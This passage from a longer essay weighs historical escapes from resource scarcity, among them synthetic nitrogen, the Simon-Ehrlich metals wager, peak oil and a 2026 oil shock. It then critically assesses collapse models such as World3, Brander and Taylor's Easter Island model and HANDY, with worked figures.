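But the world avoided a wheat famine in 1931 mainly by farming new land, rather than through Haber and Bosch's work. Wheat was so plentiful that year that prices crashed. Crookes had put the Canadian prairies' wheat at 1.29 million acres and thought people's hopes for the region were exaggerated. By 1931 Canada was growing about 25 million acres, with hardly any synthetic fertiliser. Crookes got the date wrong because he underestimated the old solution of farming more land, but he was right that people would eventually need a new one. *Wheat in 2025* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of people fed by a hectare of farmland rose from 1.9 in 1908 to 4.3 in 2008, mainly because of synthetic nitrogen.

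Synthetic nitrogen also shifted the problem from a limited stock of nitrate to how much waste the environment can absorb. Crops take up only about 35% of the nitrogen that farmers apply. The other 75 million tons a year run into rivers and lakes or escape into the air, partly as nitrous oxide, which warms the climate 265 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. *Asymmetry of safeguarding regional air and water nitrogen boundaries in China* (2026) reports that the Haber-Bosch process has doubled the natural nitrogen cycle, and lists polluted groundwater and lost biodiversity among the results. Factories get most of the hydrogen for the process from fossil fuels, so farmers who once depended on Chilean nitrate now depend largely on natural gas. Hydrogen made from water with renewable electricity could end that dependence, but it costs more.

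### The wager over five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity normally led to escapes of this kind, and that people usually ended up better off than if the shortage had never happened. In 1980 he challenged Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb*, to bet that he was wrong.

Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten for his bet with Simon, as Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) recounts. They put $200 on each metal and agreed that after ten years the loser would pay the inflation-adjusted change in total value. All five metals were cheaper in 1990, tin and tungsten by more than 60%, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576. Ehrlich said the bet meant nothing. The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013) quotes a reply in which he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire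 State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor.

Researchers have since examined who would have won the bet in other periods. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) tested every ten-year and 25-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The 1980s were among his 15 worst of the 99 ten-year periods. *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) extended the data to 2019 and measured prices by the hours an American blue-collar worker would need to work to buy the metals. On that measure, Simon wins slightly more than half the time. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war, and Simon wins more often when those years are excluded.

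| Test | Price measured in | Number of bets | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, ten years | Dollars after inflation | 99 | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | Dollars after inflation | 84 | 40.5% |
| Pooley and Tupy, ten years | Hours of work | 110 | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Hours of work | 73 | 69.9% |

These percentages are less informative than they look because the periods overlap. A bet from 1950 to 1960 and one from 1951 to 1961 share nine years of prices. The twentieth century contains only ten separate decades. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads six or more times in 38% of trials, so Ehrlich's lead in the first row could easily be due to chance.

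Pooley and Tupy report that the metals became 87% cheaper between 1900 and 2019, measured in hours of work. But wages rose because people got better at making almost everything, so metals could have become much more affordable even if mining had hardly improved. Leaving out the war years probably favours Simon too, since it removes much of the commodity boom after 2001, which had more to do with China's growth than with the War on Terror.

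Prices over the whole century are better evidence for Simon. Our World in Data finds that prices of the five metals, after inflation, are not much different from their level in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. The steep long-term rise that Ehrlich expected hasn't happened, because better mining techniques have so far made up for poorer ores.

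Whether metals have become cheaper still depends largely on the dates compared. In June 2026 copper sold for about $5.64 a pound, more than when the wager began, even after adjusting for inflation. Chen (2026), in *Chinese buyers spark bidding war for US tungsten scrap*, reports that some dealers were offered up to five times the normal market price. The wager began in 1980, after a decade of high commodity prices, which made it a good time to bet on a fall. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, therefore treat Simon's side of the wager as a short sale, a sale by someone who expects the price to drop, and judge it by what the two men could have known at the time.

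Ehrlich said he worried most about the planet's declining ability to withstand human activity, which metal prices don't measure. He and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet on 15 trends, including carbon dioxide in the air and farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on how well people were living. *Truth Serum*, a post on the blog Bet On It, reports that Simon would have won on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy, for example, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. Carbon dioxide and temperatures also rose, so Ehrlich could have won the bet he wanted too.

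### Oil after the forecasts of a peak

In 1956 the American geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production in the United States would peak between 1965 and 1970. He assumed that output from a finite stock follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, peaking when about half the oil is gone. Production peaked in 1970 at nearly 10 million barrels a day and fell to about 5 million by 2008, which made Hubbert famous. Others applied his method to the world, and many expected a peak between 2000 and 2010. The energy researcher Dave Murphy was among those who thought it had come in 2007, as he recalls in *Two Murphys, Part 2*, a debate with the physicist Tom Murphy about the future of industrial society.

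High prices and horizontal drilling made it practical to extract oil from American shale. By 2024 the United States was producing more than 13 million barrels a day, well above the 1970 peak. World demand for liquid fuels reached 107.3 million barrels a day in July 2025, according to S&P Global. That figure overstates the growth in crude oil because it includes biofuels and liquids from natural gas, but the world was clearly not running short of oil.

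Hubbert's method requires an estimate of all the oil that people will ever extract, and forecasters kept underestimating that total. Many started from reserves, which include only the deposits that companies have found and could profitably extract with current methods. Companies have little reason to look for ore or oil they won't need for fifty years. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the world had iron ore reserves of 19 billion tons in 1950, mined 37.6 billion tons over the next fifty years, and had reserves of 140 billion tons in 2000.

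Growth in production limits how long finding more of a resource can delay its peak. If production grows by 2% a year, doubling the total amount of recoverable oil postpones the peak by only about 35 years. Shale wells also lose most of their output within three years, so companies have to keep drilling new ones. The forecasters were right that easy oil was getting scarcer, but they underestimated how much oil high prices and new methods would add.

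### The oil shock of 2026

A real oil shortage came in 2026, for political reasons. War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. In *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, calls this the largest disruption in the history of the oil market. Oil flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day to 2.7 million, and crude reached a record $144 a barrel in early April, according to OGN News' *Strait of Hormuz crisis reshapes global oil markets*. Energy Digital puts the loss of supply at about 11 million barrels a day, more than twice the shortfalls of 1973 and 1979 combined.

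Governments agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves, enough to replace the missing oil for about five weeks. Semafor's *Iran energy crisis will redraw the global energy map, IEA chief says* reports that the IEA's head, Fatih Birol, called such releases only a "painkiller". World demand for liquid fuels was 99.2 million barrels a day in May 2026, 5.9 million less than a year earlier, according to S&P Global.

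Very little of that drop can have come from new technology. First-quarter sales of electric cars rose 65% on the previous year in India and 150% in South Korea, and heat pump sales rose 34% in Germany. But the world buys about 20 million electric cars a year, and if each saves five barrels of petrol a year, together they save less than 0.3 million barrels a day. In the first months, people coped mostly by travelling and manufacturing less.

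New technology will make more difference over a decade. The IEA projects that under current policies electric vehicles will displace about 5 million barrels of oil a day by 2030 and 9 million by 2035, according to S&P Global. Xinhua's *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (2026) reports that African and Asian countries rapidly increased their imports of solar panels and batteries in 2026, and that 25 countries announced new policies to promote electrification. Almost 90 gigawatts of nuclear capacity was under construction, the most in over 35 years.

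Still, the IEA thinks the push for energy security could cut oil demand by only about 4% by 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. Beer (2026) reports in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* that fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of the agency's five scenarios. A permanent loss of oil would give people a stronger reason to use less of it, since many expect a blocked strait to reopen, but it would not make cars and power stations wear out sooner.

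The shock also affected farming. Xinhua reports the IEA's warning that fertiliser shortfalls threatened food supplies. Synthetic ammonia had ended farmers' dependence on Chilean nitrate, but Gulf countries use their gas to make ammonia and other nitrogen fertilisers for export, so farmers were exposed to a war in the Gulf.

### The energy descent argument

Replacing all fossil fuels is a much larger task than coping with the loss of some oil. In *The great energy descent (short version)*, Corentin Biteau (2022) argues that it won't happen in time. He expects oil production to decline before 2040, with gas and coal lasting a little longer. He argues that the alternatives need a great deal of metal, return too little energy relative to the energy used to build them, and depend on factories and trucks that run on fossil fuels. Nor does he think higher energy prices could fund a much faster build,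 because customers would eventually be unable to afford them. Since economic output depends closely on energy, he expects a long recession that would endanger food supplies and trade. Biteau puts the probability of an energy descent in the next few decades above 85%.

His worry about **energy return** is the easiest to answer. Energy return is the energy a source delivers divided by the energy people spend to get it:

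share left for other uses = 1 − 1 ÷ energy return

At an energy return of 20, people have 95% of their energy left for uses other than producing energy, compared with 90% at a return of 10 and only 50% at a return of 2. Halving the return is therefore a nuisance if it starts at 20 but would be a disaster if it starts at 4.

Comparisons often measure oil's energy return at the well, where it is high. Refining and transporting the oil then uses more energy, and a petrol engine wastes about three-quarters of the energy it receives as heat. A solar panel in a sunny place takes about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make it, and lasts for 25 years or more. An electric motor turns most of its electricity into motion. Batteries and extra power lines reduce the advantage of renewables, but are unlikely to remove it. Dave Murphy says that renewables have a higher energy return than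 fossil fuels in his recent research, and that the return on oil was never as high as people thought.

Biteau's case about minerals is mixed. He relied partly on a Finnish calculation that assumed batteries would have to store about a month's electricity to get through winter. Readers objected that a day or two of storage would usually be enough if countries built more solar and wind power than they need in summer, connected distant regions and kept some other plants as backup. Biteau told one critic that this had lowered his confidence in the calculation. Battery makers have also replaced nickel and cobalt with iron and phosphate in many models, and sodium batteries need no lithium.

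Copper is more of a problem. *Acid test* (Els, 2026) reports the IEA's view that the outlook for supply has "worsened considerably". The Middle East war and a Chinese export ban disrupted the market for sulphuric acid, which miners use to dissolve copper out of some ores. Much of the world's sulphur is a by-product of refining oil and gas, so a shortage of fossil fuels can delay production of the copper needed to replace them, much as Biteau feared. Aluminium can replace copper in many cables, but new mines can't relieve a sudden shortage because, Biteau reports, they take 7 to 15 years to start producing.

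He cites an estimate that the transition could require up to $173 trillion of investment over three decades, or almost $6 trillion a year. Gas Outlook (2026) reports that the world will spend $2.2 trillion in 2026 on renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification, against $1.2 trillion on fossil fuels. Argus Media puts the share for renewables at around $665 billion. The $2.2 trillion is a little under 2% of world output, and $6 trillion would be about 5%. That is a heavy burden, but part of it would replace money people now spend on fuel.

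Biteau also points to studies suggesting that a recession follows when energy spending reaches about 10% of output. Such a threshold would limit how high fuel prices can go, but it matters less for a technology that keeps getting cheaper. Battery packs cost about a tenth as much per unit of storage in 2025 as in 2010. The world generated about 700 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2019 and more than 2,100 in 2024. The 2024 total was still only about 7% of all electricity, and fossil fuels still provided more than four-fifths of the world's primary energy, which is energy counted before conversion losses.

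Economic output is tied to energy use. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades and energy use by a little under 2%, and there has been no long period in which output rose while energy use fell. But primary energy includes waste heat from engines and power stations. A petrol car might use 60 kilowatt-hours of fuel to go 100 kilometres, and an electric car 18 kilowatt-hours of electricity. If everyone switched to electric cars charged with wind and solar power, primary energy use would fall sharply without anyone travelling less. A fall in Biteau's measure could therefore result from either a recession or more efficient technology.

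Biteau's 85% is hard to justify, since he underrated both the energy return on renewables and how fast solar power and batteries would grow. His argument about speed is stronger. The replacements could probably keep up if fossil fuels declined gradually over fifty years, but they could not if supplies fell by a tenth in a few months, as oil supplies did in 2026.

### Rebound and decoupling

Getting more out of each unit of a resource does not save as much as one might expect, because it also makes the resource cheaper to use. Economists call this rebound:

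rebound = 1 − actual saving ÷ expected saving

Suppose new insulation is expected to save a family 100 units of gas a year, but they keep the house warmer because heating now costs less, and save only 70. The rebound is 30%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total fuel use rises, as Jevons expected with more efficient steam engines.

Rebound was especially large in lighting. By one long-run estimate, lamps in Britain became about 1,000 times as efficient between 1800 and 2000, but each person used about 6,500 times as much light, so the energy each person used for lighting rose more than sixfold. People in 1800 had little light after dark and wanted far more than they could afford. Rebound is smaller where people already have most of what they want. For home heating and driving in rich countries, it is often between 10% and 30%. Estimates for a whole economy, which include the effects of how people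 use the money they save, are higher and less certain.

Rebound is less of a worry when scarcity keeps a resource expensive, because the high price discourages extra use. It matters more for carbon dioxide wherever emitting it is free, but a tax that rises as engines improve can keep the cost of driving level and prevent much of the rebound.

Figures on decoupling show whether efficiency has improved faster than the economy has grown. Decoupling is relative if resource use grows more slowly than economic output, and absolute if resource use falls while output grows. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the world extracted about 31 billion tonnes of crops, wood, ores, fuels, sand and gravel in 1970, and about 107 billion in 2024. Output grew about fivefold over the same period, so each unit of output took roughly 30% less material. This decoupling was only relative, because total extraction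 more than tripled.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to a record 38 billion in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project. More than thirty countries have achieved absolute decoupling over the past decade, cutting their emissions while their economies grew. Worldwide, emissions per unit of output have fallen by about 1.4% a year since 1990. They would have to fall by almost 7% a year for total emissions to drop by 4% a year while output grows by 3%.

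Some escapes from scarcity, such as England's use of coal and America's use of shale oil, added to greenhouse gas emissions. But people have sometimes solved pollution problems too. An international treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, led manufacturers to replace nearly all the refrigerants and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Rising prices did not drive the change. The ozone layer has begun to recover.

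### Arguing from "it has always worked"

Many people conclude from past escapes from scarcity that technology will overcome the next shortage too. Farsight's *The Futurist Myth of Infinite Resources* (2022) objects that this is like a European concluding that all swans are white, when Australia has black ones. But any forecast has to argue from the past, so this objection alone does little to weaken the inference. The strength of that inference depends more on how closely the past cases resemble a global failure and how many of them are independent.

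Past escapes from scarcity are less independent than they appear in a list. Bosch's fertiliser factories ran on fossil fuels, and so did the machines that let miners work poorer ores. Fertiliser, cheap metals and shale oil all came from the same two centuries of growing science and plentiful energy. If scientific progress stalled or energy became scarce, many of these escapes could fail together.

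Two centuries without a global collapse are some evidence that the risk is low, but not much. Suppose the chance of collapse is either 1% or 20% per century, and we begin by thinking the two equally likely. The chance of getting through two centuries safely is 98% in the first case and 64% in the second. After two safe centuries, we should raise the probability of the 1% case from 50% to about 60%.

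Farsight considers a longer history, in which most of the states, kingdoms and empires of the previous 7,000 years collapsed. That comparison is too pessimistic, since none of them had modern science. But none of them was global either, and how worried one should be depends largely on whether today's world has more in common with ancient empires or with its own recent past, which nobody can say with confidence.

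People who list past escapes from scarcity live in societies that survived. The Pacific island of Nauru grew rich by mining phosphate, used up nearly all of it, and lost most of its income, but it rarely appears on these lists alongside the Haber-Bosch process. If a collapse were bad enough to end the writing of history, the record before it would show no collapse that severe, however great the danger had been. People do survive smaller failures and record them, so the record still has some value, especially for judging local shortages.

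The scale of the problem is also new. Many past escapes depended on untouched land, a foreign supplier, or air and water that could still absorb the waste. Nauru could import food after its phosphate ran out, and Britain in 1931 could buy wheat from Canada. The world as a whole cannot import what it lacks, and it has already used much of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb waste.

The sceptics' record of failed predictions still counts against them. Tom Murphy replies that "not yet" doesn't mean "wrong", just as a prediction that someone will die by the age of 100 hasn't failed if that person is alive at 80. He makes a similar argument in *The Ball Comes to Rest*, where he imagines a golf ball hit in a room full of glass. Nobody can predict the bounces, but everyone knows that the ball will stop. He likewise expects modern industrial society to come mostly to a stop within about a century.

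His reply works for predictions without a date, but Crookes named 1931, and the peak oil forecasters named years that have passed. A forecasting method that is right half the time has only a 3% chance of being wrong five times in a row. These failures are not fully independent, because most of the forecasters underestimated new supplies and new methods, but that is a good reason to distrust the next forecast that makes the same mistake. The golf ball doesn't help to predict a collapse either. Growth in the use of materials must end at some point, but it could end in a long period of ups and downs, as Dave Murphy expects, without any rapid loss of complexity.

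People who doubt that technology will overcome resource limits have been better at predicting the effects of waste than at predicting shortages. Climate scientists have published projections of global warming since the 1970s, and most came close to the warming that followed. The failed forecasts were mainly about resources that have a price, such as oil and metals. Their failure is a good reason to doubt the next prediction that a metal is about to run out, but it gives us little reason to doubt warnings about the atmosphere.

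## What happens in models of overshoot when technology is added

Relieving one shortage can bring a society up against another limit. Synthetic nitrogen, for example, replaced Chilean nitrate but polluted rivers. Forecasts about a single resource miss this, but models of overshoot track population, industry, resources and waste together, so a modeller can add a technology and see which limit comes next. The results range from lasting prosperity to an earlier crash, depending mostly on what the technology does and whether it keeps improving.

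### How World3 works

World3 is the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commissioned by the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, officials and business people. The model runs from 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single country. Its main stocks, or quantities that build up or run down over time, are population, capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution.

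Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories make more goods, some of which go into building new factories. Other loops hold growth back. More people die if food per person falls, and pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. As resources run down, mining takes more capital and leaves less for everything else.

The mining loop is weak at first and then becomes very strong. In the version the team documented in 1974, obtaining resources takes 5% of industrial capital until 40% of the original stock has gone. It takes 10% when half the stock has gone, 50% when 70% has gone, and 90% when 90% has gone. By then industry can't replace its worn-out machines, so it shrinks, and farms lose the fuel and fertiliser they depend on.

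These loops might stop growth gently if they acted immediately, but there are long delays. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take up to twenty years to make people ill. Population can keep growing for 70 years after the average couple starts having fewer than two children.

Delays do more damage when growth is fast. If people take twenty years to notice the harm from pollution and another twenty to install a remedy, pollution growing by 3.5% a year will quadruple in that time. At 1% a year, it would rise by only about half. Overshoot in World3 comes from this combination of fast growth and late correction.

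### One limit after another

In the "standard run", people keep behaving as they did before 1970. Industry collapses well before 2100, and population follows, even though the team assumed that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. The team then ran the model again with added technologies, most of them starting in 1975.

| Technology in the run | What ends growth | Why |
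|---|---|---|
| None added | Resources | Mining takes the capital that factories need |
| Twice the resources | Pollution | Industry grows for longer and emits more than nature can absorb |
| Twice the resources, plus recycling that cuts new material per product to a quarter | Pollution | Plentiful materials do nothing to reduce emissions |
| The same, plus a cut in pollution per product to a quarter | Food | Farmland runs out while population is still rising |
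| The same, plus doubled crop yields | Pollution | Industry grows fourfold, which cancels the cut |
| Perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Food | Population grows more slowly, so the shortage comes about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Food, resources and pollution | Overused land erodes, and a richer population uses up materials and pollutes more |

Holding population constant did not prevent a collapse either, because industry then grew faster and used up the resources. The model reached a stable outcome only in runs that combined technology with limits on both births and industrial growth.

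Pollution ends growth in several of these runs, but the team had very little worldwide data on how it affects life expectancy, so they had to guess. They assumed that ten times the 1970 level of pollution would have almost no effect and that a hundred times would have a large one. Other curves they tried gave the same general pattern, but the strength of the effect still matters for estimating how much pollution control would be enough.

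### One-off improvements and steady ones

Each technology in these runs is a one-time improvement, while industry grows by some percentage every year. If pollution per product falls to a quarter, total pollution returns to its original level once output quadruples, which takes about 40 years at 3.5% growth.

The same arithmetic applies to resources. If a stock would last N years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate g, it will last

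years = ln(1 + gN) ÷ g

The table applies this to the team's 250-year supply, for an economy that grows by 3% a year.

| Assumption | Years until the stock is gone |
|---|---|
| No new technology | 71 |
| Twice the resources | 92 |
| Twice the resources, and a quarter of the use per product | 137 |
| Use per product falls by 2% every year | 125 |
| Use per product falls by 3% every year | 250 |
| Use per product falls by 3.4% every year | Never gone |

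Doubling the stock makes it last only 21 years longer. A modest but steady improvement in resource efficiency extends it much further, and if efficiency improves slightly faster than the economy grows, the stock lasts for ever.

In a 1972 note in *Science*, Robert Boyd added technology to a simpler model that the engineer Jay Forrester had built before World3. Technology was a variable that kept growing, and it raised harvests, saved resources and reduced pollution. Boyd also assumed that births would fall as people became richer. With these changes, population levelled off at a high standard of living instead of collapsing. Boyd had shown that the outcome depended on what the modeller believed about technology. The model therefore could not settle the dispute, and he did not conclude that the optimists were right.

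A year later, in *Models of Doom*, Cole, Freeman and two colleagues at the University of Sussex ran a similar experiment on World3 itself. They let resource discovery, recycling, pollution control and farming improve steadily. Gains of one or two per cent a year were enough to put off collapse indefinitely, as long as they came in every area where growth might otherwise hit a limit.

The World3 team argued that technology costs money and takes time. In later versions of the model, people start to improve a technology only when they see a problem. It then gets better by up to 4% a year, takes about twenty years to be fully adopted, and needs capital that could have gone elsewhere. In the "comprehensive technology" scenario described in *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021), every sector gets such technology. Its rising cost eventually lowers living standards, but there is no collapse.

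In World3, whether technology prevents collapse depends on how it is assumed to improve. Collapse still occurs if improvements are one-off, but growth can continue if they are steady, cheap and prompt. If improvement is fast but late and expensive, the model produces a moderate decline. The dispute is about which of these assumptions best describes the real world.

The historical rates are not encouraging for optimists. World output has grown about twice as fast as carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output have fallen. Material use per unit of output has fallen even more slowly, by about 0.7% a year since 1970. Herrington reports that in the comprehensive technology scenario, pollution emissions fall by 10% between 2000 and 2020, and by 48% by 2040. Actual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 2000 and 2025. Some technologies, such as solar panels and batteries,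 have improved by far more than 4% a year, but the model requires improvement in every sector at once.

### World3 against the record

Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with world data on ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. The scenarios were business as usual, business as usual with twice the resources, comprehensive technology, and a "stabilized world" in which people also choose to limit growth. A scenario counted as a match if it was within 20% of the latest figure and within 50% of its recent rate of change, and if its average error, usually measured since 1990, was no more than 20%.

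Comprehensive technology was the closest match, or tied for closest, on seven variables. Business as usual with twice the resources was closest on six, ordinary business as usual on four, and the stabilized world on three. Of the two scenarios with the most matches, business as usual with twice the resources ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while comprehensive technology leads to a gentler decline. Herrington notes that the two hardly differ before 2020, so her data can't show which one the world is following.

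Herrington's results on rates of change support the model less than the matches suggest. At the end of the data, food per person was rising in reality but falling in all four scenarios. She correctly points out that a very small change in the real figure can inflate the percentage error, but this doesn't explain why the direction was wrong in every scenario.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model to fit about 50 years of data on eight variables. They used a computer to vary 35 of its parameters one at a time, keeping whichever value most reduced the total error, and repeated this for many rounds until the error was barely falling. The final version had an 18% smaller error than the business-as-usual scenario. In it, industrial output peaks at about the present, and a collapse begins between 2024 and 2030 because resources run down.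 Pollution doesn't peak until late in the century.

Some of the adjusted parameters are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The delay before pollution does harm rises from 20 years to more than 110. The biggest change is to the average life of industrial capital, from 2 years to about 15, but the team's 1974 documentation had already put it at 14. The new version also fits the data on food and human welfare less well than the business-as-usual scenario. A better total score is weak evidence for a forecast if the search could reach it with implausible values.

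### The predicted decline and the data to 2026

Events had not confirmed World3's projections by December 2026. World industrial production was still growing in 2025, and farmers harvested a record of about 3 billion tonnes of cereals that year. Nebel and colleagues had pointed to a fall in the United Nations' Human Development Index after 2019 as a sign of the turn from growth to decline, but the index later recovered to a new high.

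The war in the Middle East reduced oil use sharply in 2026. If industrial output fell too, the decline would match the predicted date but not the predicted cause, since a blocked strait, rather than depletion, cut the oil supply. In World3, industry declines because mining and drilling take more and more of its capital. Fossil fuel investment in 2026 was about $1.2 trillion, only around 4% of world investment. This rough comparison leaves out metal mines, but it shows no sign of fuel production crowding out the rest of the economy.

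It is too early to say whether the prediction has failed, because its dates run to 2030. Nebel and colleagues also warn against relying on the timing of the peak, since resources and pollution are the hardest parts of the model to compare with data. In the two scenarios that Herrington found to match best, growth stops around 2030, so they can't be judged yet either.

A model's good fit to data from before a peak is weak evidence about what comes after it. Two simulated worlds could be identical except that one starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the initial rate of use and the other with enough for 500. Use grows by 3% a year in both. Under World3's assumptions about how much capital mining needs, the smaller stock starts to need a larger share of industrial capital after about 46 years. Until then, the two worlds produce exactly the same food, goods and people. Fifteen years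 later, mining takes half of all industrial capital in the world with the smaller stock, but still only 5% in the other. Someone could therefore fit the model perfectly to the first 46 years of data and still be unable to tell which world the data came from.

Nebel and colleagues could not determine from the data how much of the resources was left, although the date of the collapse depends heavily on it. When they began their search with the standard resource stock, it ended with a slightly smaller one. A search that began with twice the standard stock ended between the standard and doubled values, and its error was slightly smaller than the first search's.

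The model's social assumptions also come from a period of growth. People facing shortages might ration food, have fewer children or fight, but nobody has data on how a worldwide industrial society behaves while it shrinks. The Club of Rome report therefore says that any validity the model has ends when growth does, and Nebel and colleagues say the same of their version. Brian Hayes went through the model's 150 equations for *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, and came away no more confident in its predictions.

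World3 is still useful for working out what follows from a set of assumptions. It strongly supports the idea that removing one limit may only mean that growth runs into another, and that delays matter more when growth is fast. It is much weaker as evidence that a collapse will begin in a particular decade.

### Easter Island and three kinds of technology

Simpler models make it easier to trace how an assumption about technology determines the result. Many of them describe Easter Island, where, according to a once popular story, people cut down the palm forest and their population then crashed. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* notes that recent research has disproved this story. The models can still be useful, as long as nobody cites the island as proof that they are right.

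The economists James Brander and Scott Taylor published the best-known version in 1998. It has two equations:

change in forest = rS(1 − S/K) − hLS

change in population = L(fhS − m)

S is the size of the forest, K its full size and r its rate of regrowth. L is the number of people, and h is the share of the forest that each of them harvests. Each unit harvested adds f to population growth, and without any harvest the population would shrink at rate m. If the two quantities settle down, they settle at

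S = m ÷ (fh) and L = (r ÷ h)(1 − S/K)

Technology could raise h, f or r. The next table starts from Brander and Taylor's values, with a full forest of 12,000 units, and doubles each in turn. The last column gives roughly how long fairly small swings in population take to shrink by about two-thirds.

| Change | Forest that remains | Lasting population | Years for swings to shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
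| None | 6,250 | 4,792 | 960 |
| People harvest twice as fast (h) | 3,125 | 3,698 | 1,920 |
| People get twice as much from each unit (f) | 3,125 | 7,396 | 1,920 |
| The forest regrows twice as fast (r) | 6,250 | 9,583 | 480 |

In Brander and Taylor's model, better axes leave the island with fewer people and less forest. Using wood more efficiently supports more people, but the population then grows until the forest has shrunk as much as it would with better axes. Only faster regrowth supports more people without shrinking the forest, and it also makes the swings die away sooner. Brander and Taylor used this to explain why other Polynesian islands, where the palms grew faster, had avoided a crash.

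In 2000, Rafael Reuveny and Christopher Decker added technical progress to this model, in harvesting and in the growth of the resource. They found that progress could cause large swings in population and possibly a collapse. Their results depend on the Malthusian assumption that people have more children when they have more food. In most modern countries, birth rates have fallen as people became richer, so population growth need not cancel out a gain in efficiency, although higher consumption per person still can.

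Bologna and Flores (2010), in *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse*, define technology as nothing but the ability to exploit the resource. In their model, the number of people the island can support is proportional to the number of trees. The society dies out if

α × N<sub>min</sub> ≥ r

where α is the share of the trees that one person removes in a year, N<sub>min</sub> is the smallest group that can survive, and r is the rate of regrowth. In other words, the society is doomed if even the last few survivors would cut trees faster than they grow back. Better technology can only raise α, so by definition it can only bring collapse closer.

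Bologna and Flores estimate that 10,000 islanders would have removed about 1% to 3% of the remaining trees each year. They apply the same α to the Maya city of Copán and get a collapse lasting 60 to 180 years, compared with about 100 in the historical record. This is a weak test, because a range that wide would have agreed with many other histories. They get the range by taking the 100 to 300 years they assume for Easter Island and shortening it by 40%, because Copán had more people at the end.

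The condition for extinction in these equations is also hard to meet. If the forest regrew by 0.4% a year, as in Brander and Taylor's model, the population would die out only if a group needed more than 1,200 people to be viable. A smaller group could survive indefinitely on what was left, so the equations describe a large fall in population better than an extinction.

### Tainter's curve without technical progress

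Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018), in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, built a model to examine Tainter's idea that extra complexity brings diminishing returns. The simpler version has two stocks, resources and the economy. The economy turns resources into capital at a rate proportional to the size of both, and the capital wears out at a constant rate:

growth of the economy = kRE − dE

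The economy, E, grows as long as kR is greater than d, where k is the effectiveness of extraction, R is the remaining resource and d is the rate of wear. After that it shrinks, much as an epidemic fades when it runs out of people to infect.

Technology in this model could only mean a higher k, the effectiveness of extraction, which Bardi and colleagues keep fixed. If k is 0.5, d is 0.1, and the resource starts at 1, the economy peaks at about 0.49, when a fifth of the resource is left. If extraction becomes twice as effective, the economy peaks sooner and higher, at about 0.68, when only a tenth of the resource is left. The economy therefore grows larger but then has further to fall. Bardi and colleagues accept that finding new resources would change the outcome, but their equations don't include such discoveries.

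The fuller version of the model adds a stock for bureaucracy, which includes armies, courts and priests, and another for pollution. The economy then usually falls faster than it rose. Plotting production against bureaucracy gives a curve that rises, flattens and falls like Tainter's. The curve then bends back on itself, so a society that halves its bureaucracy on the way down does not regain the production it had when bureaucracy was last that small. Plotting industrial output against services in World3 gives a similar loop.

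Bardi and colleagues take these curves as support for Tainter, but the two-stock version, which has no bureaucracy, also produces such a curve. Its production falls because the resource runs out, which is the type of explanation that Tainter found insufficient. We therefore can't determine from the curve's shape whether complexity or depletion caused the decline.

### HANDY and the right amount of extraction

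HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics) is a family of small models that began with a 2014 paper. The original model had two classes, and a greedy elite could starve the workers and bring down the society. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, from September 2026, uses a single class. It tracks population, renewable resources and reserves of goods, and adds a stock of non-renewable resources. When reserves per person run low, deaths exceed births.

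A larger non-renewable stock doesn't prevent collapse in this model. Tripling the initial stock lets the population peak higher and last longer before it collapses. With a very large stock, the society can look stable for a long time. If people extract the stock faster, the population rises further and falls more abruptly. Wasting up to 30% of what they extract makes little difference, lowering the peak slightly and bringing the collapse forward.

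Any society that survives in HANDY ends up living on renewable resources alone, and its lasting population is

population = (E − B)(B + C − E) ÷ B

where E is the rate at which people can extract renewable resources, B is what each person consumes, and C is nature's capacity to regrow. Extraction must be greater than consumption, but not by more than C. If B and C are both 1, the lasting population is 0.16 when E is 1.2, 0.25 when E is 1.5, and 0.16 again when E is 1.8. It reaches zero when E is 2. Better tools help a society that can barely feed itself and ruin one that already takes as much as nature can supply. If C rises to 1.5 while E stays at 1.5, the population doubles to 0.5. As on Easter Island, technology that speeds up regrowth is much safer than technology that speeds up harvesting.

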